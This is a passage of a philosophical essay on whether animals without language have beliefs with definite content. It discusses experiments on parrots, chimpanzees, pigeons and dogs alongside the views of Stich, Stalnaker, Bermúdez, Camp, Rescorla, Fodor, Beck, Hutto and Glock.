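A child who only rules out B has no reason to prefer any of the other three cups, but one who understands how the cups are paired will choose A. It must hold a reward, while C and D each have an even chance of holding one. Children of two and a half failed this test, although much younger children pass the two-cup version.

In a study published in 2019, Irene Pepperberg and her colleagues gave the same task to Griffin, a grey parrot. He succeeded, and did better than five-year-old children. Control trials showed that he had not simply learned to choose the cup next to the empty one. But he is only one bird. Pepperberg's group had also taught him to use English words for things like colours and shapes, which makes him a rather awkward example of a creature without language.

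*The Lower Bounds of Belief* treats logical inference as a sign that an animal's thoughts have a structure like that of language. But Griffin could have solved the task without any mental equivalent of "or" or "not". Suppose he gives each cup a chance of one half at the start. When B turns out to be empty, its share passes to A:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before B is opened | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
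| After B is opened | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Griffin then chooses the cup with the highest number. José Bermúdez has made a related suggestion about "not", that an animal may have opposed representations, such as *present* and *absent*, and reason from one to the other without a general way of denying things. On either account, what Griffin sees in one cup changes what he expects in another, which is enough for the kind of inference Stich's sketch requires.

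Jan Engelmann and his colleagues argued in 2021 that chimpanzees, too, consider alternative possibilities. In a 2023 experiment, chimpanzees could keep two pieces of food only by protecting them from a human competitor. They protected both pieces more often when the competitor might go for either than when his target was clear. A chimpanzee that settled on a single guess would have protected only one. But each piece may have seemed threatened, and the chimpanzees may simply have responded to both threats. That would require two expectations at once, but not the thought that exactly one of them was right.

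### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Beliefs should also change when the evidence does. In Stich's example, Fido drops his belief about the bone when he sees that it has gone, but he can see clearly that the room is empty, so he has little evidence to weigh. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested what chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda do when the evidence conflicts.

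In the first experiment, one of two boxes contained food. A chimpanzee received a clue pointing to one box and chose a box, then received a clue pointing to the other and chose again. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) reproduces the procedure. The weak clue was a rattle from inside a box, and the strong clue was a view of the food through a glass pane. In the second experiment, the rattle was the strong clue and traces of food behind a box were the weak one. On some other trials, the chimpanzee made only one choice and got whatever was in the box, so it could not tell in advance whether its first choice would be final.

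The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the weak clue came first. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that 15 animals took part in these two experiments, and that a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand in each. If the chimpanzees had just followed the most recent clue, they would have switched equally often in either order. Their response to a rattle also depended on the other clue, since they tended to trust a rattle less than a view of the food but more than crumbs.

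Schleihauf and colleagues compared the chimpanzees' choices with a formal model of rational revision, which Projeto GAP describes as Bayesian. The basic idea of such a model is fairly simple. A clue's strength is how much likelier we are to get it if the food is in the box it points to than if the food is in the other box. If the two boxes start out equally likely, then after one clue for each box

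odds that the food is in A = strength of the clue for A ÷ strength of the clue for B.

A rational animal that first chose A should therefore switch to B exactly when the clue for B is stronger, and the order of the clues should not affect its final choice.

An animal could follow this rule in the first two experiments just by choosing the box with the best clue. The other three experiments make that less plausible. ScienceAlert describes one in which the researchers added a third box with no clue, then removed the one with the strong clue. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue, so they still remembered it after getting the stronger one. In another experiment, the extra evidence was either new or redundant. On the Bayesian model, a clue that repeats what the animal already knows should add almost nothing, because it would be just as likely wherever the food was.

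The last experiment discredited a clue without giving any reason to prefer the other box. In one version, a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled. The experimenter then took out a stone, which would explain the rattle, or, in comparison trials, a leaf, which wouldn't. In the other version, the chimpanzee had seen what looked like an apple through blurry glass, and the experimenter revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple on it or a clear screen. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports that 22 animals switched boxes significantly more often when the clue was discredited, with no sign of a difference between sounds and pictures.

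The rattle seems the better test because the sound is over in both cases, so the animal has to connect the stone with a noise it heard earlier and give that noise less weight as a result. With the apple, a chimpanzee might just be reacting to what it can see now, a picture in one case and perhaps still an apple in the other.

According to IFLScience's *Chimps can revise beliefs when confronted with conflicting evidence*, the chimpanzees made the rational choice two to three times as often as the other one, so between a quarter and a third of their choices were irrational by the model's standard. People make such errors too, so this is only a weak objection to crediting chimpanzees with beliefs.

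Schleihauf and colleagues go further and conclude that the chimpanzees represent their evidence *as* evidence and reflect on it. Engelmann, who worked on the study, says in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that it is very hard to explain what they did without some notion of reflection. The experiment with the stone is the best support for this. But a chimpanzee that had learned what makes boxes rattle could become less confident that there was food when it saw the stone, without thinking about its own reasons. People often revise their expectations this way without noticing. If chimpanzees do reflect on their reasons, that would be a problem for Davidson, who thought that only a creature with language could think about its beliefs. The case that they have beliefs in Stich's sense doesn't depend on whether they reflect.

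*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* also reports an experiment on disagreement. Each of 22 chimpanzees chose a box, with or without evidence, and then watched a competitor choose the other one. The chimpanzee could tell whether the competitor had seen evidence, but not what the evidence was. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. This result is weaker than the others, since chance would produce it about one time in 23. The two conditions also differ in both the chimpanzee's own evidence and the competitor's, so the chimpanzees may have switched more often simply because they had little reason to stick to a choice made without evidence.

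### How exactly the experiments fix what an animal believes

These studies make it hard to maintain that rats, jays and chimpanzees have only Thorndike's habits. They also provide more evidence about content than Stich expected from any research. Colwill and Rescorla's rats distinguished the food that the lever earned from the food that the chain earned, so they expected a particular food from the lever, not just something good. The jays distinguished a fresh worm from an old one in the same place. In each case the experimenters gave the animal a reason to treat two things differently and watched whether it did.

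We could also use a devaluation test with the chimpanzees, to narrow down what one believes instead of to establish that it has a belief. When a chimpanzee chooses the rattling box, we might say that it believes there is an apple inside, or only that there is food inside. If it had eaten apples until it was tired of them, but still wanted peanuts, we might learn from its interest in the box which description is closer.

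Repeating such tests would give us a longer list of the differences that matter to the animal. Stich thought such a list leaves something out, and Dennett denied it. The tests wouldn't settle their disagreement, because both would expect the chimpanzee to make the same choices.

Christopher Krupenye, who led the 2016 study of whether apes expect people to act on false beliefs, thinks the chimpanzees on Ngamba Island were reflecting in some way, but he told Scientific American that he is agnostic about what they were thinking. A person in their place might think "I hear rattling, so there's probably an apple in the box". It is unclear how an animal without language could represent a proposition like that, and the chimpanzees may have been thinking mainly in pictures.

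## Thoughts that are not built like sentences

If chimpanzees do think mainly in pictures, it isn't surprising that English sentences describe their thoughts badly, since they describe photographs badly too. "A man is standing by a red car" leaves out nearly everything in a photograph of the scene, and it isn't obvious which longer sentence would be the right one. Stich attributed our difficulty in saying what Fido believes to Fido's lack of beliefs like ours. Since the 1980s, several other philosophers have tried to explain the difficulty by the structure of animal thoughts.

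### What Fido rules out

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker doubts that the content of a belief is built like a sentence, even in people. He describes representing something as distinguishing between possibilities, and we can model the content as a set of possible situations. This is close to Hintikka's theory of belief.

Suppose one object is buried in the yard. It is by the fence, under the apple tree or at the gate, and is either a real bone or a good plastic copy. At first Fido rules out none of these six situations. Then he watches his master by the fence, burying something that looks and smells like a bone.

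| | By the fence | Under the apple tree | At the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bone | open | ruled out | ruled out |
| Plastic copy | open | ruled out | ruled out |

The content of Fido's belief is the two situations he has not ruled out. As on Hintikka's theory, Fido does not strictly speaking believe that there is a real bone there, though his master, who bought it from a butcher, does.

If nobody in the neighbourhood makes plastic bones, we can leave the bottom row out of the model. "There is a bone by the fence" is then true in exactly the situation Fido leaves open, and the ordinary report is correct. So which sentence fits Fido depends on which possibilities we are considering. Stich's later theory also made reports of belief depend on context, but this account doesn't require us to compare Fido's state with our own.

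We can also use the model to answer one of Davidson's questions. The dog in Malcolm's story has no information about the ages of trees, so its beliefs don't rule out situations in which some other tree is older than the oak. We should therefore deny that it thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight.

The problem arises when two sentences are true in exactly the same situations. Water is H₂O in every possible situation, so if Fido believes there is water in his bowl, he believes there is H₂O in it. Truths of arithmetic also hold in every situation, so Fido, like anything else with a belief, believes that 17 is prime. Stalnaker answers that, for people, some belief reports are partly about sentences. Someone who doubts a theorem has failed to see that a certain sentence expresses a truth. Stalnaker (1990) made some concessions to the view that thought has linguistic form, but kept defending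 coarse-grained content. His appeal to sentences can't help with Fido, who has no language. But Fido's case needs less explanation, because nothing he does would make us want to say that he believes there is water in the bowl but doubts that there is H₂O in it.

Some of the missing distinctions do matter for behaviour. A triangle has three equal sides in exactly the situations where it has three equal angles. Two pigeons could learn to peck at such triangles, one by comparing the sides and the other by comparing the angles. On Stalnaker's account, they would believe the same thing about each triangle. But they would probably react differently from each other to a squashed square, which has equal sides and unequal angles. To predict that, we need to know *how* each pigeon represents the shape.

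*Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), a University of Toronto dissertation, prefers a theory by Jon Barwise and John Perry. They build the contents of beliefs from limited parts of the world, such as a bone's being by a fence, rather than from complete ways the world might be. On this theory, an animal can have a belief about a bone without also believing the truths of arithmetic.

### When digging pays

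José Bermúdez proposed a theory specifically for creatures without language in his book *Thinking Without Words* (2003). The theory develops a remark that Frank Ramsey made in 1927. A chapter titled *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Toward an Ontology* retells Ramsey's example, in which a chicken stops eating a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. Ramsey suggested that we can call what the chicken does a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous.

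Philosophers call this approach success semantics. On this view, the content of a belief is the condition that would have to hold for the creature to get what it wants by acting on it. Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, notes that Bermúdez thinks the theory is probably wrong about human thoughts. Bermúdez's strategy is to take theories that are too simple for us and see whether they work for creatures whose thinking is more limited.

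For Fido, the theory might go like this:

1. Fido wants something to chew. Because of what he believes, he digs by the fence. This gets him what he wants only if there is something chewable there.
2. Later he is full, but wants to keep his food from the neighbour's dog. Because of the same belief, he lies down by the fence. This too gets him what he wants only if there is something chewable there.
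3. So the content of his belief is that there is something chewable by the fence.

We don't have to decide whether Fido has the concept of a bone, but several other conditions could equally be the content of his belief. His digging also fails if the ground has frozen, if the bone is too deep, or if his master calls him in. If we include everything success requires, we credit him with a belief about frost, and if we leave some conditions out, we need a reason for omitting those and not others. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that recent revisions of the theory don't solve its problems, and that one of the hardest is the endless number of unforeseen obstacles that could make an action fail.

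The choice of description is also a problem. The poisonous caterpillars may be exactly the ones that contain a certain toxin, and exactly the ones that make chickens ill. Leaving them alone then benefits the chicken in the same cases, whichever description we use for its belief. Bermúdez accepts that the success condition only identifies a state of affairs, and *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Modes of Presentation* (Bermúdez, 2003) argues that to explain behaviour we must add how the creature apprehends that state of affairs. His interpretation of the rats in the cross-shaped maze attempts this, and it seems the more promising part of his theory because it relies on experiments that could have come out differently.

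Another option is to accept that there is no exact answer. Bergman compares the indeterminacy of some simple representations to the vagueness of "bald", a word we can use even though there is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins. Bergman also argues that we could accept indeterminacy in simple representations without having to accept it in propositional attitudes.

Jerry Fodor, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, attacked its account of desire. Bermúdez identifies what an animal wants by what would end its behaviour, so a hungry animal wants food because getting food stops it from foraging. Fodor replied that a fed animal may go on foraging because it intends to hoard, and that someone who wants salted peanuts tends to reach for more after eating some. The objection also bears on belief, because in success semantics what an animal believes depends on what would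 satisfy its desires.

### Maps and what they leave out

Bermúdez counted a choice as a genuine decision only if the animal bases it on the likely consequences. Carruthers thought this excludes too much. A bird that chooses the nearer of two food stores may not think about what flying will cause, but neither does a thirsty man who remembers the beer in the fridge and walks over to it. Carruthers argued that animals that navigate already have simple beliefs and desires. The Tunisian desert ant zigzags up to a hundred metres across featureless ground in search of food, then runs straight back to within centimetres of its nest. Birds and mammals can also learn where landmarks lie relative to one another and use the same knowledge to reach different goals.

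Psychologists call such knowledge a cognitive map. Elisabeth Camp has studied what maps can and can't represent, and how they differ from sentences. *Why Maps are Not Propositional* (Camp 2018) deals only with physical maps, but much of it would apply to Fido if he had something like a map of the yard in his head.

One marker on a map represents many relations at once. If we mark the post office, we show that it is inside the strip mall and nearer to the park than to the grocery store. Someone with a list of sentences would have to infer some of these facts from others. But maps are bad at representing general facts. We can write that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun without saying where, but to show this on a map we have to put that person somewhere.

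A missing marker on a map often represents a missing thing, as when a published chart shows no rock in a channel. But this depends on the map's purpose. If Camp sketches the route from a hotel to a party and marks one petrol station, nobody concludes that it is the only one on the way. Mapmakers can even represent "or", for instance by colouring two alternative locations in stripes, but that works because they have given stripes a special meaning. Sentences can also express different things with the same words in a different order, as "Bob loves Mary" and "Mary loves Bob" do. Camp could not construct anything quite like this with maps. Maps also seem unable to express "everyone who is carrying a gun is standing next to someone who owes money to someone in a blue shirt".

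If Fido has a mental map with food marked by the fence, "the food is by the fence" states only one of the many facts on the map. The same marker also puts the food to the left of the shed and nearer to the gate than to the apple tree. Asking which of these Fido believes, or how many beliefs he has about his food, would be rather arbitrary. This is a reason, separate from his ignorance of anatomy, why no single sentence seems exactly right.

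Camp accepts that an extremely long sentence could carry the same information as a map, just as we could describe a picture dot by dot, but such a sentence would tell us little about how anyone uses the map. Carruthers points out that an animal could have a "mental map" without having anything map-like in its head. It might store a sentence for each landmark, giving the distance and direction of some others, and calculate the rest. Both arrangements could guide the same journeys, so to tell them apart we would do better to look for thoughts that are easy to express in a sentence but hard to show on a map, such as the thought that there is food *somewhere* in the yard.

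### The hound and the third road

In 1615 John Preston of Queens' College, Cambridge, defended the claim that dogs use logic in a debate before King James. Aberdein quotes his example of a hound that knows the hare has gone this way or that, smells that it has not gone this way, and runs the other way "with open mouth". The example is a version of Chrysippus's dog with two roads instead of three. Rescorla (2009) argued in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition* that probabilistic reasoning with maps explains the dog's behaviour as well as logic does.

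Suppose the dog has three maps that differ only in which road the quarry took, and gives each map a probability. Suppose also that the dog misses a real scent one time in ten, but never smells one that isn't there. When it finds no scent on a road, it multiplies the probability of that road's map by one tenth, then scales all three probabilities so that they add up to one.

| | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 |
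|---|---|---|---|
| Before sniffing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| No scent on road 1 | 1/21 | 10/21 | 10/21 |
| No scent on road 2 either | 1/12 | 1/12 | 10/12 |

The dog now has good reason to run down the third road without stopping to sniff. None of its maps contains anything that means "or" or "not". It represents the alternatives by having several maps, and represents a road as unlikely by giving the map for that road a low probability.

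Making the dog's nose less reliable wouldn't help us decide between the two explanations. After heavy rain, a dog that weighed probabilities should be less certain about the third road and more inclined to check it, but so should a dog that reasoned logically from premises it was unsure of. One could also suspect that handling probabilities requires something like language. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Rescorla deals well with this objection. He takes his models from robotics, and *Cognitive maps and the language of thought* uses them to argue that a process can be rational even if it works only on maps, whose structure is geometric rather than logical.

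Rescorla's explanation shows that the dog may not need the concept of "not". Bermúdez argued that no animal without language could have that concept. On his view, using "not" requires being able to think about how the truth of one thought affects the truth of another, which nobody can do without sentences to express those thoughts. Butterfill finds both steps doubtful. Bermúdez accepts that someone who thinks the cat is not here is thinking about the cat, and it is unclear why they would also need to be able to think about truth.

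### A language of thought in animals

Fodor had no patience with the idea that animals have a different kind of mind. He had long held that thinking uses an inner language, and he argued in his review roughly as follows:

1. Much of thinking consists in drawing inferences.
2. Inferences need symbols, and pictures can't express thoughts such as "it isn't raining" or "if it rains, the picnic is off".
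3. So human thinking needs something like sentences.
4. Human minds evolved from animal minds, and babies without language grow into adults with it.
5. So, without evidence to the contrary, we should suppose that animals and babies think in something like sentences too.

Rescorla classes Fodor and Stalnaker together as holding that thought with and without language is fundamentally the same. However, Fodor thinks all thought is built like sentences, while Stalnaker doubts that any content is. Rescorla's example of the dog weakens Fodor's argument because it shows how maps with probabilities could serve some of the functions of "or" and "not". But the dog's problem is easy, and nobody has shown that such maps could support all the inferences that animals make.

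Michael Tetzlaff and Georges Rey argue that even honeybees have an inner language, and Carruthers holds that a bee can have a thought composed of concepts, such as, roughly, that nectar is 200 metres north of the hive. Bees may also be able to learn abstract rules. In a 2001 experiment that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, bees learned to fly down whichever corridor had the same colour as the room they had entered by. When the experimenters used smells instead of colours, the bees chose the corridor with the same smell. It is hard to see how a map could represent the rule "choose the one that is the same". But a bee might not represent the rule at all, and might simply detect a match between what it senses now and what it sensed a moment ago.

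Gareth Evans proposed a stricter test for conceptual thought, the generality constraint. A thinker that can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, anyone who can think that the bone is hard and the fence is wet must also be able to think that the bone is wet and the fence is hard. Sentences recombine like this without limit. A bee that can represent nectar to the north and water to the south can presumably represent water to the north, but it may not be able to combine everything it represents so freely. Carruthers thinks the constraint is too strong. He suspects that human thoughts only seem to meet it because we can put them into words.

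Baboons keep track of who belongs to which family and which families outrank others. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth similarly claimed that this requires a language of thought. Camp replied that baboons could do it with another kind of representation, such as a branching diagram like a family tree. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found her case convincing.

Even if Fido does have a language of thought, Stich's difficulty remains. Fido would have an inner sentence about the bone, but we would have to translate it, and his inner word for bones would also apply to convincing fakes. This would not have troubled Fodor, who thought that a theory can be true whether or not anyone can test it, and gave string theory in physics as an example. On his view, animals may well have beliefs with definite contents that we cannot discover.

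### Forty pecks

Jacob Beck also thinks that animals have real thoughts with real contents, and he asks why nobody can say exactly what those contents are. In *Why we can't say what animals think*, Beck (2013) argues that the best explanation is probably that animal thought has a different format from human language. His clearest examples are thoughts about quantities.

Many animals can judge which of two numbers is larger, but they do so in a way that approximately follows Weber's law. The smallest difference they can detect is proportional to the numbers they are comparing:

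smallest detectable difference = *k* × the number.

If *k* is a quarter, a pigeon can just tell 8 pecks from 10, but it can tell 40 pecks from a larger number only if that number is at least 50. Ditz and Nieder (2016) found this pattern in two carrion crows with numbers from 1 to 30. In *Visual numerical cognition in pigeons*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that pigeons represent small numbers more precisely than large ones.

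The usual explanation is that the animal represents a number by an inner quantity that grows with it, as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature. Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, calls this the mirroring conception of analogue representation and distinguishes it from two others. The inner quantity varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, and varies more for larger numbers. Suppose that its standard deviation is a fifth of the number. If the pigeon compares *n* pecks with a larger number *m*, and the errors follow a normal curve, then

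chance of choosing the larger = Φ( (*m* − *n*) / (0.2 × √(*m*² + *n*²)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value.

| Numbers | Difference | Smaller ÷ larger | Chance of choosing the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 78% |
| 40 and 50 | 10 | 0.80 | 78% |
| 40 and 41 | 1 | 0.98 | 53% |

The pigeon tells 40 from 50 as well as it tells 4 from 5, because the ratio is the same, but it does little better than chance with 40 and 41.

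Suppose the pigeon has just made forty pecks, and we want to put its estimate of that number into words. "Forty" is too precise, because the pigeon hardly distinguishes forty from forty-one. "Between thirty-five and forty-five" gives the estimate sharp limits, but the pigeon's responses change gradually, with no sudden drop at forty-six. "About forty" is better, but it still describes the estimate by its distance from an exact number. English number words divide quantities into equal steps that the pigeon's representation lacks.

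Beck (2011), a talk titled *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, discussed the condition that conceptual thoughts must be able to recombine. In an article with the same title, Beck argued that thoughts about quantities don't meet this condition. Our pigeon can represent forty pecks as fewer than fifty, and forty-one as fewer than fifty-two. It therefore seems to have all the parts it needs to represent forty as fewer than forty-one, but it can't reliably do so. By contrast, anyone who understands the sentences "forty is less than fifty" and "forty-one is less than fifty-two" also understands "forty is less than forty-one".

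*Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* replies that pigeons could have "numerical-ish" concepts, which represent amounts more diffusely than ours and could meet the constraint. If the pigeon has no separate concepts of forty and forty-one, its failure to compare them is not a failure to recombine its concepts. This seems a fair reply about concepts, but Beck's explanation of our difficulty in saying what the pigeon thinks still stands, since we have no words for such diffuse amounts either.

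Stich would presumably explain the difficulty by the beliefs the pigeon lacks, such as that forty is even or that forty-one comes next. But if we show a human adult forty dots for half a second, too briefly to count them, she will also find it hard to tell them from forty-one. She shares nearly all our beliefs about numbers, yet "it looked to her as if there were forty" is still too precise. A difference in format can explain why, but a lack of beliefs can't.

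More research wouldn't remove the difficulty either. Even if we discovered the exact curve of a pigeon's errors, "the pigeon believes that its pecks have a mean of forty and a standard deviation of eight" would be no better as a report of its belief than Stich's list of molecules was for Fido. So Beck and Stich agree that we might know everything about an animal and still have no content sentence for its belief. But for Stich, an animal would become easier to describe if it came to share more of our beliefs, while for Beck it would remain hard to describe, however much it learned, as long as it thought in a different format.

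Beck's explanation makes it easier to accept that the pigeon has beliefs. A thermometer reading that falls between two marks isn't mysterious, and a pigeon that takes forty pecks to be more than fifty has made a mistake, whether or not we have a word for its estimate. But his explanation may cover only some of what animals think. Fido's trouble with plastic bones doesn't seem to involve imprecise quantities, and Stich's appeal to missing beliefs still seems useful in that case. Dogs may not fit Beck's explanation even when they judge quantities. In *Do dogs follow Weber's Law?*, Stevens, DeBoer and colleagues tested whether dogs' preferences between amounts of food depend on the ratio or the difference between them. Their results did not support the dependence on ratio that the law requires.

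In a later paper with Sam Clarke, Beck argued that animals' number sense represents numbers themselves, not an exotic substitute. This is compatible with his earlier view if we distinguish what a thought is about from how the thought represents it. We could then truly report that the pigeon believes, of the number forty, that it is less than fifty, but we would still have no sentence that expresses how the pigeon represents forty.

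### Belief without content

Daniel Hutto suggests that we can't find the content of an animal's basic beliefs because those beliefs have none. In *Why believe in contentless beliefs?* (2013), he supposes that Malcolm's dog had chased a squirrel up the tree instead of a cat. He sees no principled way to settle questions such as whether the dog would then have had a different belief, or whether it believes in both cases that there is "something chaseable" up there. He blames the assumption that a believer must always represent things as being a certain way, truly or falsely.

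Hutto thinks a belief can be directed at a situation without representing it in this way. The dog's attitude is directed at the tree and the animal that went up it, and affects what the dog does, but it is not an attitude to a proposition. In his view, only creatures with language have beliefs that are true or false. Stich had left open whether a state with no specifiable content would be a peculiar belief or no belief at all. Hutto considers belief without content the most basic kind, and thinks people have such beliefs too.

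Hutto's main argument is that nobody has explained where content could come from without language. Cognitive scientists often describe brains as extracting, storing and combining information. But information in the sense of a reliable connection is everywhere. The number of rings in a tree's trunk is reliably connected with its age, but nothing in the tree represents it as being, say, forty years old. Hutto thinks that to get from such connections to content, scientists have to imagine parts of the brain communicating as speakers do, and that this is only a metaphor.

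This is a serious challenge to Carruthers and Fodor. Rescorla and Beck also need to answer it, since a map or an inner quantity must represent something. But it proves less than Hutto wants, because the lack of an agreed theory of content is a poor reason to think that animals' mental states have no content, especially when we can sometimes find out which of several descriptions guides what an animal does.

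Hutto also needs to explain how contentless beliefs combine. Learning how fast crickets spoil changed where Clayton's jays searched, because they had hidden *crickets* in those places. If a jay's memory is merely directed at a place in the tray, without representing what is there, it is hard to see why learning about crickets would change where the jay searches.

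## Approximate content and degrees of belief, 2000 to 2026

Hutto keeps animal belief by giving up its content. Hans-Johann Glock (2020), in *Determinacy of content*, thinks the two can't be separated. He grants that few arguments against animal belief have lasted, but holds that nobody has rebutted one objection, which he attributes to Stich and Davidson. He reconstructs it like this:

1. Ascribing beliefs to animals is vacuous unless something counts as an animal's believing one specific content rather than another.
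2. Because animals have no language, nothing counts as an animal's believing one specific content rather than another.
3. So ascribing beliefs to animals is vacuous.

The conclusion is about our reports, not directly about the animals. If someone says that a dog has a belief about a tree, but that no possible fact about the dog would favour "there is a cat up it" over "it is on fire", they have told us almost nothing. Glock's version covers both Davidson's worry that too many content sentences fit the dog and Stich's worry that none does, because in either case we would have no reason to choose one content over another.

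Some philosophers reply that we can ascribe beliefs without any specific content. Glock disagrees and argues that animals can have specific beliefs without language.

### Finding believers before saying what they believe

To make a "naked" ascription is to credit an animal with a belief without specifying what it believes. Starzak and Newen defend something close to naked ascription. They argue that the question of what an animal believes arises only once we have good reason to think it has beliefs, and that flexible use of information can give us such a reason.

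Their argument relies on decoupled representation, which is stored information that isn't tied to one response and can serve many goals. They take the idea from Kim Sterelny, who wrote that beliefs are "relevant to many possible actions, but functionally specific to none". Ruth Millikan calls the opposite a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, a single state that both registers a fact and directs a response. The ants that remove dead nestmates have pushmi-pullyu representations, since removing the body is all they do when they detect oleic acid.

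Learning isn't enough to make a representation decoupled. When a predator approaches on foot, a nesting piping plover pretends to have a broken wing, lures the predator away and then flies off. Plovers can learn that a particular person who has come close without attacking is harmless, but this only changes what sets off the display. Starzak and Newen report that once a plover near its nest has identified something as a predator, the display is its only response. Curry (2023), in *Morgan’s Quaker gun and the species of belief*, describes even more rigid behavior, in which the birds perform the display whenever a predator comes near, whether or not there are eggs or young in the nest. That is hard to reconcile with their learning to ignore harmless people, but on both accounts a plover that has registered a predator responds in only one way.

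Vervet monkeys have both rigid and flexible representations. They escape from eagles, snakes and leopards in different ways, so what they register about each predator is closely tied to one response. But they use what they know about social relations in many different actions. We therefore can't classify a whole species as simply rigid or flexible.

This seems a good account of what distinguishes beliefs from simpler states, but it doesn't refute Glock's first premise. Starzak and Newen attack the claim that we can be justified in ascribing beliefs only if we are justified in ascribing *particular* beliefs. Glock's premise is weaker, because it requires only that there be a fact about what the animal believes, even if nobody knows what that is.

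The test for flexibility seems to presuppose this. Suppose Fido digs by the fence, guards the spot from other dogs, and finds another way round when the gate is shut. To count these as three uses of the same information, we have to assume that one state about that spot is responsible for all three. Unless the state is about that spot, we have no reason to group the actions together. Starzak and Newen partly concede this in a footnote, where they allow that we may already be ascribing content when we identify what an animal has learned. They treat that content as a provisional guide to which animals deserve closer study. So we may be able to establish that an animal has beliefs before we can put its beliefs into words, but not that it has beliefs without content.

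### Narrowing down the content

Glock's own answer is that there are non-linguistic "modes of presentation", or ways of thinking of a thing, and that we can work out an animal's modes of presentation from its needs and capacities. He calls this method "hermeneutic ethology" and bases it on the debate about radical translation, the imaginary task of interpreting a wholly unknown language. The translator has to begin with what the speakers can perceive and what probably matters to them. Davidson described how to interpret a stranger in much this way, but thought the method could work only with speech.

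Glock holds that we narrow down the content of an animal's belief by excluding what it could not be. We could try this on the imaginary Fido who does tricks for bones but refuses dog biscuits and all other scraps. He has just seen his master bury a bone by the fence.

| What Fido might believe is by the fence | Can we exclude it? |
|---|---|
| The thing his master bought on Tuesday | Yes, because nothing he does depends on days or purchases |
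| Part of a skeleton | Yes, because nothing he does depends on anatomy |
| Something to eat, of whatever kind | Yes, if he ignores a biscuit buried in the same way |
| A bone like the ones he chews | No |
| Something hard that smells and tastes of meat | No, unless we find such a thing that he ignores |

Choosing between the last two is difficult. We could bury a flavoured plastic bone, but Fido might chew it until the flavour had gone and then leave it, which fits either description. Glock accepts that some choice like this will usually remain unsettled. He calls this an "imponderability of the mental" and holds that it doesn't prevent us from ascribing beliefs to animals.

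An animal's mistakes can also help. Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, recommend a test that Colin Allen proposed in 1999. According to Allen, we may reasonably credit an animal with a concept of X when:

- it systematically tells some Xs from some things that are not Xs;
- it can detect some of its own errors in doing so;
- because it can detect them, it can learn to do better.

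By Allen's test, a young chimpanzee would have a concept of a nut if it sometimes mistook a stone for a nut, noticed, and made the mistake less often. Fido might pass a similar test. If he drops the plastic bone and sniffs the next one for longer before he bites, he was presumably looking for something other than plastic. Stich thought that Fido's failure to spot a good fake would be evidence against his having our concept of a bone. By Allen's test, Fido can be fooled and still have a concept, provided that he can detect his mistakes and learn to make fewer of them. But passing the test doesn't show which word should replace "X" in "a concept of X". The chimpanzee may be learning to recognise nuts, or only things with food inside, and we would need some other way to rule one of these out.

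Carruthers doesn't think we need to find the right word, because we can describe a thought from the outside even if no human could share it. For example, if we found out whether his termite-fishing ape can tell termites from ants, we would know more about her belief without being able to think it ourselves. He is therefore more willing than Glock to suppose that an animal's concepts might be completely alien to us. Both think that a creature without language can have definite beliefs.

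Whether this refutes the argument depends on what "one specific content rather than another" means. If it means that exactly one content must remain, Fido still doesn't meet the requirement, because two descriptions remain in the table. If it means only that some contents must be right and others wrong, he does. The weaker reading seems enough to keep a belief attribution from being empty, just as a doctor who has ruled out all but two illnesses has told her patient a good deal, even without a complete diagnosis.

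### Whether reports of human belief are exact

Starzak and Newen add that we demand more of belief reports about animals than of those about people. In an example they borrow from Eric Schwitzgebel, Davy comes home from his first day at school in tears. His mother could tell his father that Davy thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict, or that he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy may not know her name or that she is Mexican, but either report explains why he is crying.

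The choice of words can also depend on the listener. Suppose Tom thinks that Jake stole Connor's car, and Connor knows Jake only by his street name, T-Bone. Anyone telling Connor this should say "Tom thinks T-Bone stole your car", even if Tom has never heard the nickname.

These examples don't help much with Fido. They are transparent reports, in which only the name of the person the belief is about changes. The rest of the content sentence still has to fit. Davy must have some idea of what it is to be too strict, and Tom must know what stealing is. As Stich pointed out against Armstrong, English doesn't let us swap predicates as freely as names, and with Fido the problem is the predicate "is a bone". Davy can also tell us how he thinks of his teacher, so an exact report is available.

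Starzak and Newen's argument from holism is better. If holism about content is true, no two people believe exactly the same thing, so every report of someone else's belief is an approximation. Yet we still use beliefs to explain what people did two thousand years ago, although those people lacked many of ours. Starzak and Newen also quote Beck's remark that "indeterminacy begins at home", meaning that we distort some of our own thoughts when we put them into words.

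Stich had used similar premises in 1983 to argue that scientific psychology should do without belief reports. Anyone who defends animal belief by saying that human belief reports are just as loose therefore has to explain why this looseness doesn't also count against human belief.

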